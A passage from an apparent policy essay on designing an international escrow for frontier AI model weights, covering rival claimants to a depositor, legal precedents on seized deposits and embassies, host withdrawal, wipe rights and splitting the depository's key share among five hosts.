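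Judges have good reasons to defer to their government on recognition. Otherwise, an English court would have to interpret Venezuela's constitution and decide who its lawful president was. The custody terms could have avoided both problems by giving the decision to somebody else.

Suppose two people claim the American presidency after a disputed election. One tells the depository to return A's model, and the other agrees to let B test it. If the depository's terms don't cover this, a Swiss court hearing the dispute would not have to follow the English rule, but the Swiss foreign ministry would be an obvious place to ask who is president. Switzerland would then be choosing who controls a frontier model, and both claimants and China would have a reason to threaten it with tariffs.

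The Bank of England could ask a court for help because it was already subject to the court's jurisdiction. An immune depository that did the same might have to waive its immunity. If it kept its immunity and had no rule for choosing between claimants, its director would have to decide alone.

Delay also does more damage to a model than to gold. The gold roughly doubled in value while the boards argued, but B would learn almost nothing about A's current abilities from a frontier model that had spent seven years in a vault. Officials in A who wanted to prevent a test could start a dispute over who represented A, knowing that a long freeze would serve them as well as winning. A leadership dispute should therefore stop withdrawals but not releases that the treaty requires.

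Companies can have rival leaders too. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed to his return within five days. If a company were the depositor, a keeper could receive conflicting instructions during a dispute like this. Making A's government the depositor avoids that problem, and A can settle its developer's internal disputes under its own law.

To prepare for disputes over who governs a state, each state could give the depository a list of, say, five officials and require three of them to sign any instruction. The depository should not treat possession of A's key share as proof of authority, because soldiers who seized a ministry could also seize the share. If another group challenged the list, arbitrators would decide whether it was still valid.

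The arbitrators will need a test that does not depend on recognition by the host, such as accreditation at the United Nations. Maduro's diplomats continued to represent Venezuela there while Britain recognised Guaidó, so this test would have led to the opposite of what the English courts decided. No single host controls accreditation, but the General Assembly can put off difficult decisions, as it did for years over Myanmar's seat after the 2021 coup. The arbitrators should therefore treat UN accreditation as evidence and rule by their own deadline, even if the Assembly has not decided.

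### Seeds that only the depositor can withdraw

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault has much simpler rules. Norway opened it in February 2008, inside a mountain on an Arctic archipelago, to store spare seeds from gene banks around the world. Norway owns the building, but each gene bank still owns the seeds it deposits. They arrive in sealed boxes that the vault's staff do not open, and only the depositor may withdraw them.

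War in Syria led to the first withdrawal. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) had its main gene bank near Aleppo and had sent copies of most of its collection to Svalbard. By 2015 the fighting prevented it from running the gene bank normally. It withdrew about 38,000 samples that year for new collections in Lebanon and Morocco, and more in 2017 and 2019. It grew new seeds from them and began sending replacements to Svalbard in 2017.

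ICARDA is an international organisation, so Norway did not have to decide whether the Syrian government or its opponents spoke for the depositor. If the seeds had belonged to Syria's agriculture ministry, two rival ministers might each have asked for them.

An AI escrow cannot give the depositor, A, sole control over withdrawal, because A could then remove its model the day before a test. A should be able to withdraw a model only with B's consent or a fixed period after depositing a newer one. A period of two years would give B time to compare the two models.

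### Uranium that belongs to the keeper

The IAEA both stores and owns the uranium in its fuel bank in Kazakhstan. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the east of the country. Donors gave about $150 million to create the reserve, but their gifts did not make them part-owners, so they cannot ask for a share back.

The 2015 host agreement lets the IAEA keep its own property in Kazakhstan, while Kazakhstan remains responsible for the safety and security of the plant. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked and its neighbours could otherwise stop the bank's uranium from leaving, the IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017.

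Switzerland is also landlocked, so a disk leaving by road would have to cross another country, although a flight from California can land in Zurich without stopping elsewhere. The depository should make short transit agreements with France and Germany that prevent customs officers or courts from holding the disk. Otherwise, a host that is free to release the file might still be unable to get it out of the country.

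To buy from the uranium bank, a state must have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA, have no unresolved inspection problems before the agency's board, and pay in advance. The IAEA's Director General applies these criteria, so neither Kazakhstan nor a donor has to approve the sale. Two rival governments could still claim to represent the buying state, but the bank has no outside depositor whose authority could be disputed.

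A might find it hard to accept the same arrangement for its weights. The IAEA bought a standard commodity with donated money, whereas A's developer would be giving its most valuable secret to a body in which B has a say. An owner can normally use or sell what it owns, so A would have to negotiate away most of the rights the depository had just acquired.

### Why returning the weights proves so little

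A thief could copy A's file in about half an hour without disturbing the original. By contrast, when the Bank of England returns 31 tonnes of gold, it no longer has that gold. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count its containers. Seeds are easier to copy than gold or uranium, but a thief would have to open a sealed box, plant some and wait for a harvest.

A matching hash on the returned disk would therefore not show that nobody had kept a copy. Watching the depository wipe a disk would not show this either, because a copy could be on another disk.

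A's developer also still has the original, so it rarely needs the deposited copy back. ICARDA, by contrast, needed its seeds because the war had cut it off from the main collection. A mainly wants ownership so that it can stop others from using the model.

Property law is poorly suited to giving A that power. Swiss property law is mainly about physical objects, so it clearly covers ownership of a disk but probably not of the numbers stored on it. For the numbers, the developer would have to rely on trade secret law, contract and perhaps copyright. A clause stating only that "title remains with the depositor" could achieve less than A expected. The treaty should also forbid any use that it does not expressly allow.

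When A withdraws a deposit, destroying the depository's key share protects A more than returning the disk does. If the depository has kept no copy of its share, B has only one of the two shares needed and cannot open a stolen copy of the encrypted file without A. Encrypting the file again with a new key would not help, because the old shares would still open an old copy. A cannot prove that the depository kept no copy of its share, so A should assume that a deposit may be permanent. The treaty must separately settle what happens to the remaining data when the whole agreement ends.

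The table compares the earlier deposits with the terms proposed here.

| Deposit | Owner | Who may take it out | Whose instruction counts | If two authorities claim to speak for the depositor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian assets, 1981 | Iran | Iran after the certificate, or the United States if the deal failed | Algeria's central bank | The issue did not arise |
| Venezuelan gold | Venezuela's central bank | Its board | The same board | English courts followed their government's recognition decision |
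| Svalbard seeds | The gene bank | The gene bank | The gene bank | The issue did not arise for ICARDA |
| Kazakhstan uranium | The IAEA | A state that qualifies and pays | The IAEA's Director General | There is no outside depositor |
| A's model | The depository owns the disks, and the developer keeps its rights in the weights | A, with B's consent or two years after depositing a newer model | Certifiers named under the treaty | Withdrawals stop, releases continue and arbitrators decide |

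### An instruction clause for the running example

The following clause is modeled on Algeria's certificate. A and B each appoint one certifier, and those two choose a third from neither state.

> The Depository owns the storage devices. The Depositor and its developer keep all their rights in the deposited material, and no one may use it except as this Treaty allows. The Depositor may withdraw material with the other Party's consent, or two years after depositing a newer model. The Depository shall make a release if two of the three Certifiers confirm in writing that this Treaty requires it. Their certificate shall state the deposit's hash, the recipient and the permitted use. The Depository shall act 72 hours after receiving the certificate, unless the Tribunal suspends the release. If rival authorities claim to represent a Depositor, no one may withdraw its material until the Tribunal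 decides between them, which it shall do within 30 days. Releases shall continue. Recognition by the host state or a Party shall not decide the matter. Only the Tribunal may decide whether a certificate is valid. A valid certificate binds the Depository. No court or authority of the host state may review, delay or prevent a release.

Suppose the treaty provides for a test on 1 March and A's certifier refuses to sign. B's certifier and the neutral one sign at noon on 2 March. A then has until noon on 5 March to persuade the tribunal to suspend the test. If A fails, the depository adds its key share to B's inside the test machine. A can withhold its own share without affecting the result.

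This arrangement gives the neutral certifier a lot of power, so the release conditions should be as factual as Algeria's. The certifier can easily confirm that a test date has arrived or that A has kept inspectors out for ten days. An accusation that A has secretly trained a forbidden model requires weighing evidence, so the tribunal should decide it before the certifiers act.

The clause has the tribunal decide whether a certificate is valid because courts have found ways around attempts to exclude them. In *Anisminic* (1969), a British statute provided that no court could question a compensation commission's determinations. The House of Lords held that a determination based on a serious legal error did not count as a determination, so the ban did not protect it. A Swiss judge could similarly reason that a defective certificate was not a certificate. The clause makes that argument harder,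 though no wording can guarantee that a court will stay out.

### The case for letting a judge intervene

A's developer has a serious objection. If two certifiers take bribes, or somebody forges their signatures, the depository could release a secret, and nobody could undo the release. A local judge might be able to stop it the same day. The Swiss constitution guarantees access to a court, though legislation may make exceptions. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also makes it risky to block a claim without offering a reasonable alternative.

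A and B can answer that the clause moves review to another body but does not abolish it. The tribunal would have to be available at all times. If appointing arbitrators took three months, the tribunal could not meet a 72-hour deadline, so A and B should choose them before the first deposit. The developer should be able to apply to the tribunal directly, because its own government might not want to defend it. A suspension could last 14 days at most, unless the tribunal found that the certificate was invalid.

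Letting Swiss courts suspend releases would bring back the problem with the gold. A claimant often needs only a plausible case to get a temporary order, and appeals can keep the order in place for years. If B had to wait for that process to end before testing a model, A could deposit the model and still prevent any useful test.

The reply is strongest when the release is a test inside a secure enclave, because a mistake would reveal only a short result. It is weaker if the treaty lets B take away readable weights. For such a release, it would be worth waiting 30 days and getting the tribunal's approval first. The developer would still have no protection against a corrupt tribunal, although a single host-state judge could also be corrupt or yield to government pressure.

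Switzerland has its own reason to accept the exclusion. If two rival leaders of the United States, or of China, claimed the same model, the Swiss government could refer them to the tribunal, and recognizing one of them would not give that leader control of the model.

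## Preparing for seizure, war or withdrawal by the host

The tribunal could rule against Switzerland, but it would have no police to enforce the ruling in Geneva. Under any host agreement, inviolability makes a seizure unlawful but does not physically prevent it. A and B therefore have to plan for a host that breaks the agreement as well as for one that ends it lawfully.

### Tehran, Quito and East Jerusalem

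Militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and Iran's leaders soon endorsed the occupation. The United States took the case to the International Court of Justice on 29 November, and on 15 December the court ordered Iran to return the embassy and free the hostages. Iran ignored both that order and the final judgment of May 1980, which required it to give up the building and its archives and to pay compensation.

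Iran released the hostages in January 1981 in exchange for the assets that passed through the Algerian escrow. As part of the settlement, the United States dropped its claim for compensation and barred the hostages from suing Iran. Congress did not approve payments to them until December 2015. Iran never returned the embassy's files. Staff had tried to shred the secret ones during the attack, but the militants pieced many back together and published them in dozens of volumes.

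A host can raid protected premises within hours of deciding to act. On 5 April 2024, Mexico granted asylum to Jorge Glas, a former Ecuadorian vice-president convicted of corruption, who was sheltering in its embassy in Quito. Hours later, Ecuadorian police broke into the embassy and arrested him. Mexico cut diplomatic relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice. Ecuador filed its own case, accusing Mexico of misusing the embassy to shield a criminal. A host that raided a depository would probably make a similar accusation.

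Mexico also asked the Court for an interim order protecting the embassy. The judges unanimously refused in May 2024. JURIST's *ICJ rejects Mexico's request for preventive measures against Ecuador to protect embassy* (2024) describes a note that Ecuador sent four days after the raid, when it already held Glas, promising to respect the premises, property and archives from then on. Newsday reports that the Court's president saw "at present no urgency" in view of such assurances.

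The case was still open in November 2026 (El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026)). Ecuador's president said in June that he would like to restore relations (Xinhua's *Ecuadorian president seeks to restore diplomatic ties with Mexico* (2026)). In July Mexico's president demanded that Ecuador admit it had invaded the embassy (CR Hoy's *México insiste en que Ecuador violó su embajada y el asilo diplomático* (2026)). A judgment will bind both countries, but the Court cannot enforce it (Mexico News Daily's *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice*, quoting Reuters).

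The East Jerusalem case is closer to a depository's because the premises belonged to an international organisation. In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws to end the work of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. According to the headnotes of the Court's later opinion, published by the UN (2025), Israel also contended that its 1967 agreement with the agency had ended, and the agency had to leave its compound in the city.

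On 22 October 2025, in response to a request from the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice advised by ten votes to one that Israel must fully respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's, and the immunity of UN property "from any form of interference" (*Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025)). Advisory opinions are not binding in themselves. The Court noted that the Assembly had not asked it to address the legal consequences of Israel's conduct (*The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel's Obligations* (2025)). Israel's foreign ministry rejected the opinion as an attempt to impose political measures, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion issued on the obligations of Israel*.

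The opinion did not stop the seizures. On 8 January 2026 the UN Secretary-General wrote to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that the compound was still inviolable UN premises (UN (2026)). Twelve days later, Israeli bulldozers razed several large buildings there (L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented attack' as Israel demolishes buildings at east Jerusalem HQ* (2026)). UNRWA said that Israeli forces had also confiscated its staff's devices (ICTJ's *Israel Bulldozes UNRWA Buildings in Occupied East Jerusalem* (2026)). If a host state raided a depository, the confiscated devices could include the disks holding the deposited material.

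On 25 August more than 50 Israeli personnel with four armoured vehicles entered UNRWA's training centre at Kalandia. It was their fifth unauthorised entry there since May, according to Anadolu Agency's *UN condemns Israeli raid on Qalandia Training Center in occupied East Jerusalem* (2026). Netanyahu justified the seizure by saying that UNRWA employees were involved in terrorism and in the Hamas attack of October 2023 (i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026)). The UN had dismissed nine employees in 2024 after its investigators found that they might have taken part in that attack. The UN maintains that Israel must vacate and return the premises (Xinhua's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026)).

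These cases are famous partly because they are rare. States host thousands of embassies and international offices and hardly ever storm them, and Switzerland has no dispute with a depository comparable to Israel's with UNRWA. But few embassies contain anything as valuable as a frontier model, and when a state did break in, no court order recovered what it had taken.

Iran released the hostages because it wanted its money back. A and B could put similar pressure on a host by promising in advance to impose joint sanctions if it seizes the vault. Losing both markets would badly hurt Switzerland. But the promise would do little to deter a seizure that one of the rivals had encouraged.

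In the UNRWA case, the Court based its findings on inviolability and immunity on the UN Charter and the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges, so ending the 1967 agreement would not have freed Israel from those duties. A depository protected only by its host agreement would lose that protection if Switzerland ended the agreement. Switzerland should therefore also accept the same inviolability clause in the AI treaty itself, so that it could escape the clause only by leaving a treaty with both the United States and China.

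### A host under occupation

A well-meaning host can lose control of its territory. In 1939 and 1940, Belgium entrusted nearly 200 tonnes of gold to the Bank of France. The bank shipped it to West Africa, but after France's defeat the Vichy government gave it to Germany. After the liberation, the Bank of France replaced the gold from its own reserves, which worked as a remedy because gold bars are interchangeable.

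The bank's staff worked under a government that could no longer refuse German demands; they had not stolen anything. To guard against such coercion, the depository's treaty should suspend the powers of all officers in Switzerland if foreign troops enter the country or the Swiss government can no longer act freely. Officers elsewhere would then control the depository's key share. Two of the three certifiers should be able to trigger the suspension, since a government under duress might not be able to admit it.

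Soldiers could still carry away the disks. If their government had never signed the host agreement or the AI treaty, neither would bind it. A missile could also destroy the building, so the encrypted spare copy should be kept outside the region as well as the country.

### Notice to leave

A host that only wants to remove the depository can lawfully end the agreement. Under the data embassy agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, either side may terminate with 24 months' written notice. Luxembourg may then hand the archives, equipment and licences only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify that person, it must protect them as well as it protects its own archives and give them only to a "legal representative" of Estonia.

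Estonia has good reason to plan for this. The Soviet Union annexed it in 1940, and Estonia's consulate in New York continued to represent the old republic for half a century. In a similar crisis, Luxembourg would have to decide who lawfully represented Estonia. Britain's decision on the same question about Venezuela determined who controlled that country's gold. The standard of protection is also weaker than it looks. Luxembourg's officials can presumably read Luxembourg's own archives, so treating Estonia's data the same way would protect it less against the host than against thieves.

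Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law would give guest countries 120 days to retrieve their data after their agreement with the kingdom ended, according to EnterpriseAM. That is about a sixth of the time allowed in the Estonian agreement. A government with enough influence could negotiate a longer period in its bilateral agreement.

An escrow cannot copy the Estonian rule on who receives the data. If Switzerland returned A's model to A, then B would lose its access because of a decision made in Bern. The disks should go to another site of the depository. A suitable clause would be:

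> The host state may end this agreement on 24 months' notice. Its duties shall continue until the last device holding deposited material has left its territory. It shall let the Depository carry these devices to the reserve site named in the Treaty and shall hand them to no one else. Tests and releases due under the Treaty shall go ahead during the notice period.

The second sentence expressly keeps the premises inviolable between termination and handover, which the Estonian text does not. The last sentence prevents A from delaying a test by persuading Switzerland to give notice.

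### What a move would take

Suppose that, when Switzerland gives notice, the vault contains fifty deposits of 2 terabytes each. Copying all 100 terabytes at a gigabyte a second takes about 28 hours, and hashing the new copy takes another 28. The disks would fit in a suitcase. Training records could take longer, since Harack and colleagues say the largest digital objects, such as training data sets and big models, range from gigabytes to petabytes. Copying a petabyte at the same speed would take nearly twelve days on one drive, or about 28 hours on ten drives in parallel.

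The depository should leave the files in their original encryption during the move. If an encrypted file's hash matches the one recorded in Geneva, B knows that the file is the one it tested. Encrypting the files again would change their hashes, so somebody would have to decrypt each model inside a secure enclave and check it again.

Checking the new building takes much longer than checking the files. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busiest when they first verify a data centre's hardware, and to return later for repairs, random checks and challenges by the other side. They also warn that checking every part of an existing building could offset some of the savings from not constructing a new one.

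The times below are rough estimates for the running example. The ready site already has a host agreement, a spare copy of the files and a test machine that both rivals have inspected.

| Task | Reserve site ready | No reserve site |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and check the files | One or two days, to check the spare copy | Two or three days |
| Carry the disks abroad | No wait, because the spare copy is there | Days, or weeks if a transit country objects |
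| Inspect the building and test machine | About a month | Six months to a year |
| Get a licence for the AI chips | Done in advance | Three months or more |
| Conclude a host agreement | Done in advance | One to five years |

On these figures, 120 days would be enough to rescue the files from any host, but model testing could resume in that time only if a reserve site was ready. Even 24 months could be too short to find a new host from scratch. The IAEA took nearly five years to get a host agreement for its uranium bank.

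A and B should therefore sign the reserve agreement before the first deposit and rehearse the move once a year by testing one model from the spare copy. The second site would be useful even if Switzerland never asked the depository to leave. Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral sites in different jurisdictions could check compliance independently, for instance after a political challenge to a result.

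### The right to wipe the site

Two years' notice would not protect the depository if soldiers arrived without warning. Harack and colleagues expect both rivals to fear a physical attack that exposes their secrets. Each might therefore keep the right to wipe or even destroy every device on the site that can store data, without asking the other.

Letting a party wipe the site when it detects an intruder would do little harm if the site already deletes sensitive data after each check. In a vault of long-term records, a violator could use the same right to destroy evidence. Suppose A has secretly trained a forbidden model and B is about to examine A's deposited training records. The night before the examination, A could claim to have detected an intruder and wipe the vault.

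The right should therefore be broad in the test room and narrow in the vault. Models are readable only while the test machine is running, and cutting the power clears its working memory. Sensors could cut the power automatically during a break-in. Harack and colleagues suggest cameras, radar, acoustic detectors and accelerometers, among other sensors, for detecting tampering. A false alarm would spoil the day's test, but the depository could run it again.

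A wipe is less necessary for the vault, because raiders who take the encrypted disks without the key can't read them. If A still insists on one, each disk can have a second layer of encryption with its own key, kept inside the building. Erasing that 32-byte key makes the disk unreadable in less than a second, while overwriting a 2-terabyte file at a gigabyte a second takes 33 minutes.

The spare copy abroad should have no such switch, so that the evidence survives if A wipes the vault in Geneva. A will object that it could not destroy this copy in an emergency, but B should insist, since an escrow that A can erase at will gives B very little. The treaty should also treat a wipe as a breach unless there was a real attack, and let the tribunal presume that any records lost would have shown a violation. Courts draw similar inferences against litigants who destroy documents.

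### Splitting the depository's key share among five hosts

The depository's key share needs its own protection against a hostile host. If A leaves the treaty while a test is still due, anyone who destroys that share stops B from opening A's model. If B steals the share, it needs only the encrypted file to open the model.

The depository could use Shamir's scheme again to divide its share into five pieces, set the scheme to require any three of them to rebuild it, and keep each piece in a different country. None of the five should be a country that stores the file. A sealed device in a bank safe could hold each piece, without a dedicated vault, but each country would have to sign an agreement with the same archives clause.

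Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 5% chance of failing while the deposit lasts, either by refusing to release its piece or by losing it. If one country holds the whole share, the depository has a 5% chance of losing access to it. If five hosts each hold a piece, the depository can rebuild the share from any three, so it loses access only if three or more hosts fail.

If the failures are independent, the chance that three particular hosts fail and the other two do not is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.0113%. There are ten ways to choose the three, which gives 0.113%. Adding the cases where four or five fail brings the total to about 0.12%, roughly one-fortieth of the 5% risk with a single host.

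Some disasters would affect every host at once. The United States could sanction the depository as it sanctioned the International Criminal Court, or all five storage devices could contain the same fault. If such a shock has a 1% chance, the total risk is 1% plus 99% of the 0.12% independent risk, or about 1.1%, and the shock accounts for nine-tenths of it. Adding hosts would hardly help. With nine pieces and any six needed, the independent risk falls to about 0.06%, but the total is still nearly 1.1%.

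The number of pieces needed to rebuild the share also determines how hard it is to steal. Requiring any two pieces instead of any three would let the depository survive the loss of three pieces, but a thief would also need only two. The table uses a 5% chance that any one piece is stolen and a separate 5% chance that any one is lost, and it leaves out events that could affect several pieces at once.

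| Pieces needed out of five | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that the depository loses too many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A threshold of three of five balances the risk of theft against the risk of a missed test. A might prefer four because A fears theft more, and B might prefer two because B fears a missed test more.

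### Why allied hosts count as one

All these figures except the 1% shock assume that hosts fail independently, which is unlikely among allies. If three of the five hosts always act together, a single decision removes three pieces, and the chance of losing the share is 5%, the same as with one host. If only two always act together and the other three are independent, the chance is about 0.7%, six times the figure for five independent hosts.

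Three EU members would be a poor choice because a single EU sanctions regulation could stop all of them from dealing with the depository. Australia, Canada and New Zealand would worry China because all three share intelligence closely with the United States. If they passed on their pieces, the United States could rebuild the depository's share and combine it with its own. It would then need only the encrypted file to open a Chinese model. The United States would have the same objection to three governments that depended on Chinese loans.

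Countries that are far apart can still have political ties. Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates are thousands of kilometres apart, but all belong to BRICS, as does China. BRICS is much looser than a military alliance, but an American negotiator would still take the shared membership into account. The members of any one alliance, sanctions bloc or intelligence partnership should together hold no more than two of the five pieces, and no more than two should be stored on devices made by the same company.

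The depository can also recover when one host fails. In the small example with the key 7, the shares were 11, 15 and 19. The holders can renew them without revealing the key by adding 3, 6 and 9, which are points on a random line through zero. The new shares, 14, 21 and 28, still give the key 7. But a thief who combines the first old share, 11, with the second new one, 21, gets a line that crosses the vertical axis at 1 instead of 7.

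If one host seized its piece, the other four could renew theirs in the same way and delete the old ones, which would make the seized piece useless. They could then make a new fifth piece for a replacement host. This might take a day or two once the officers were in touch, so it works when hosts fail one at a time but not when one event affects all five.
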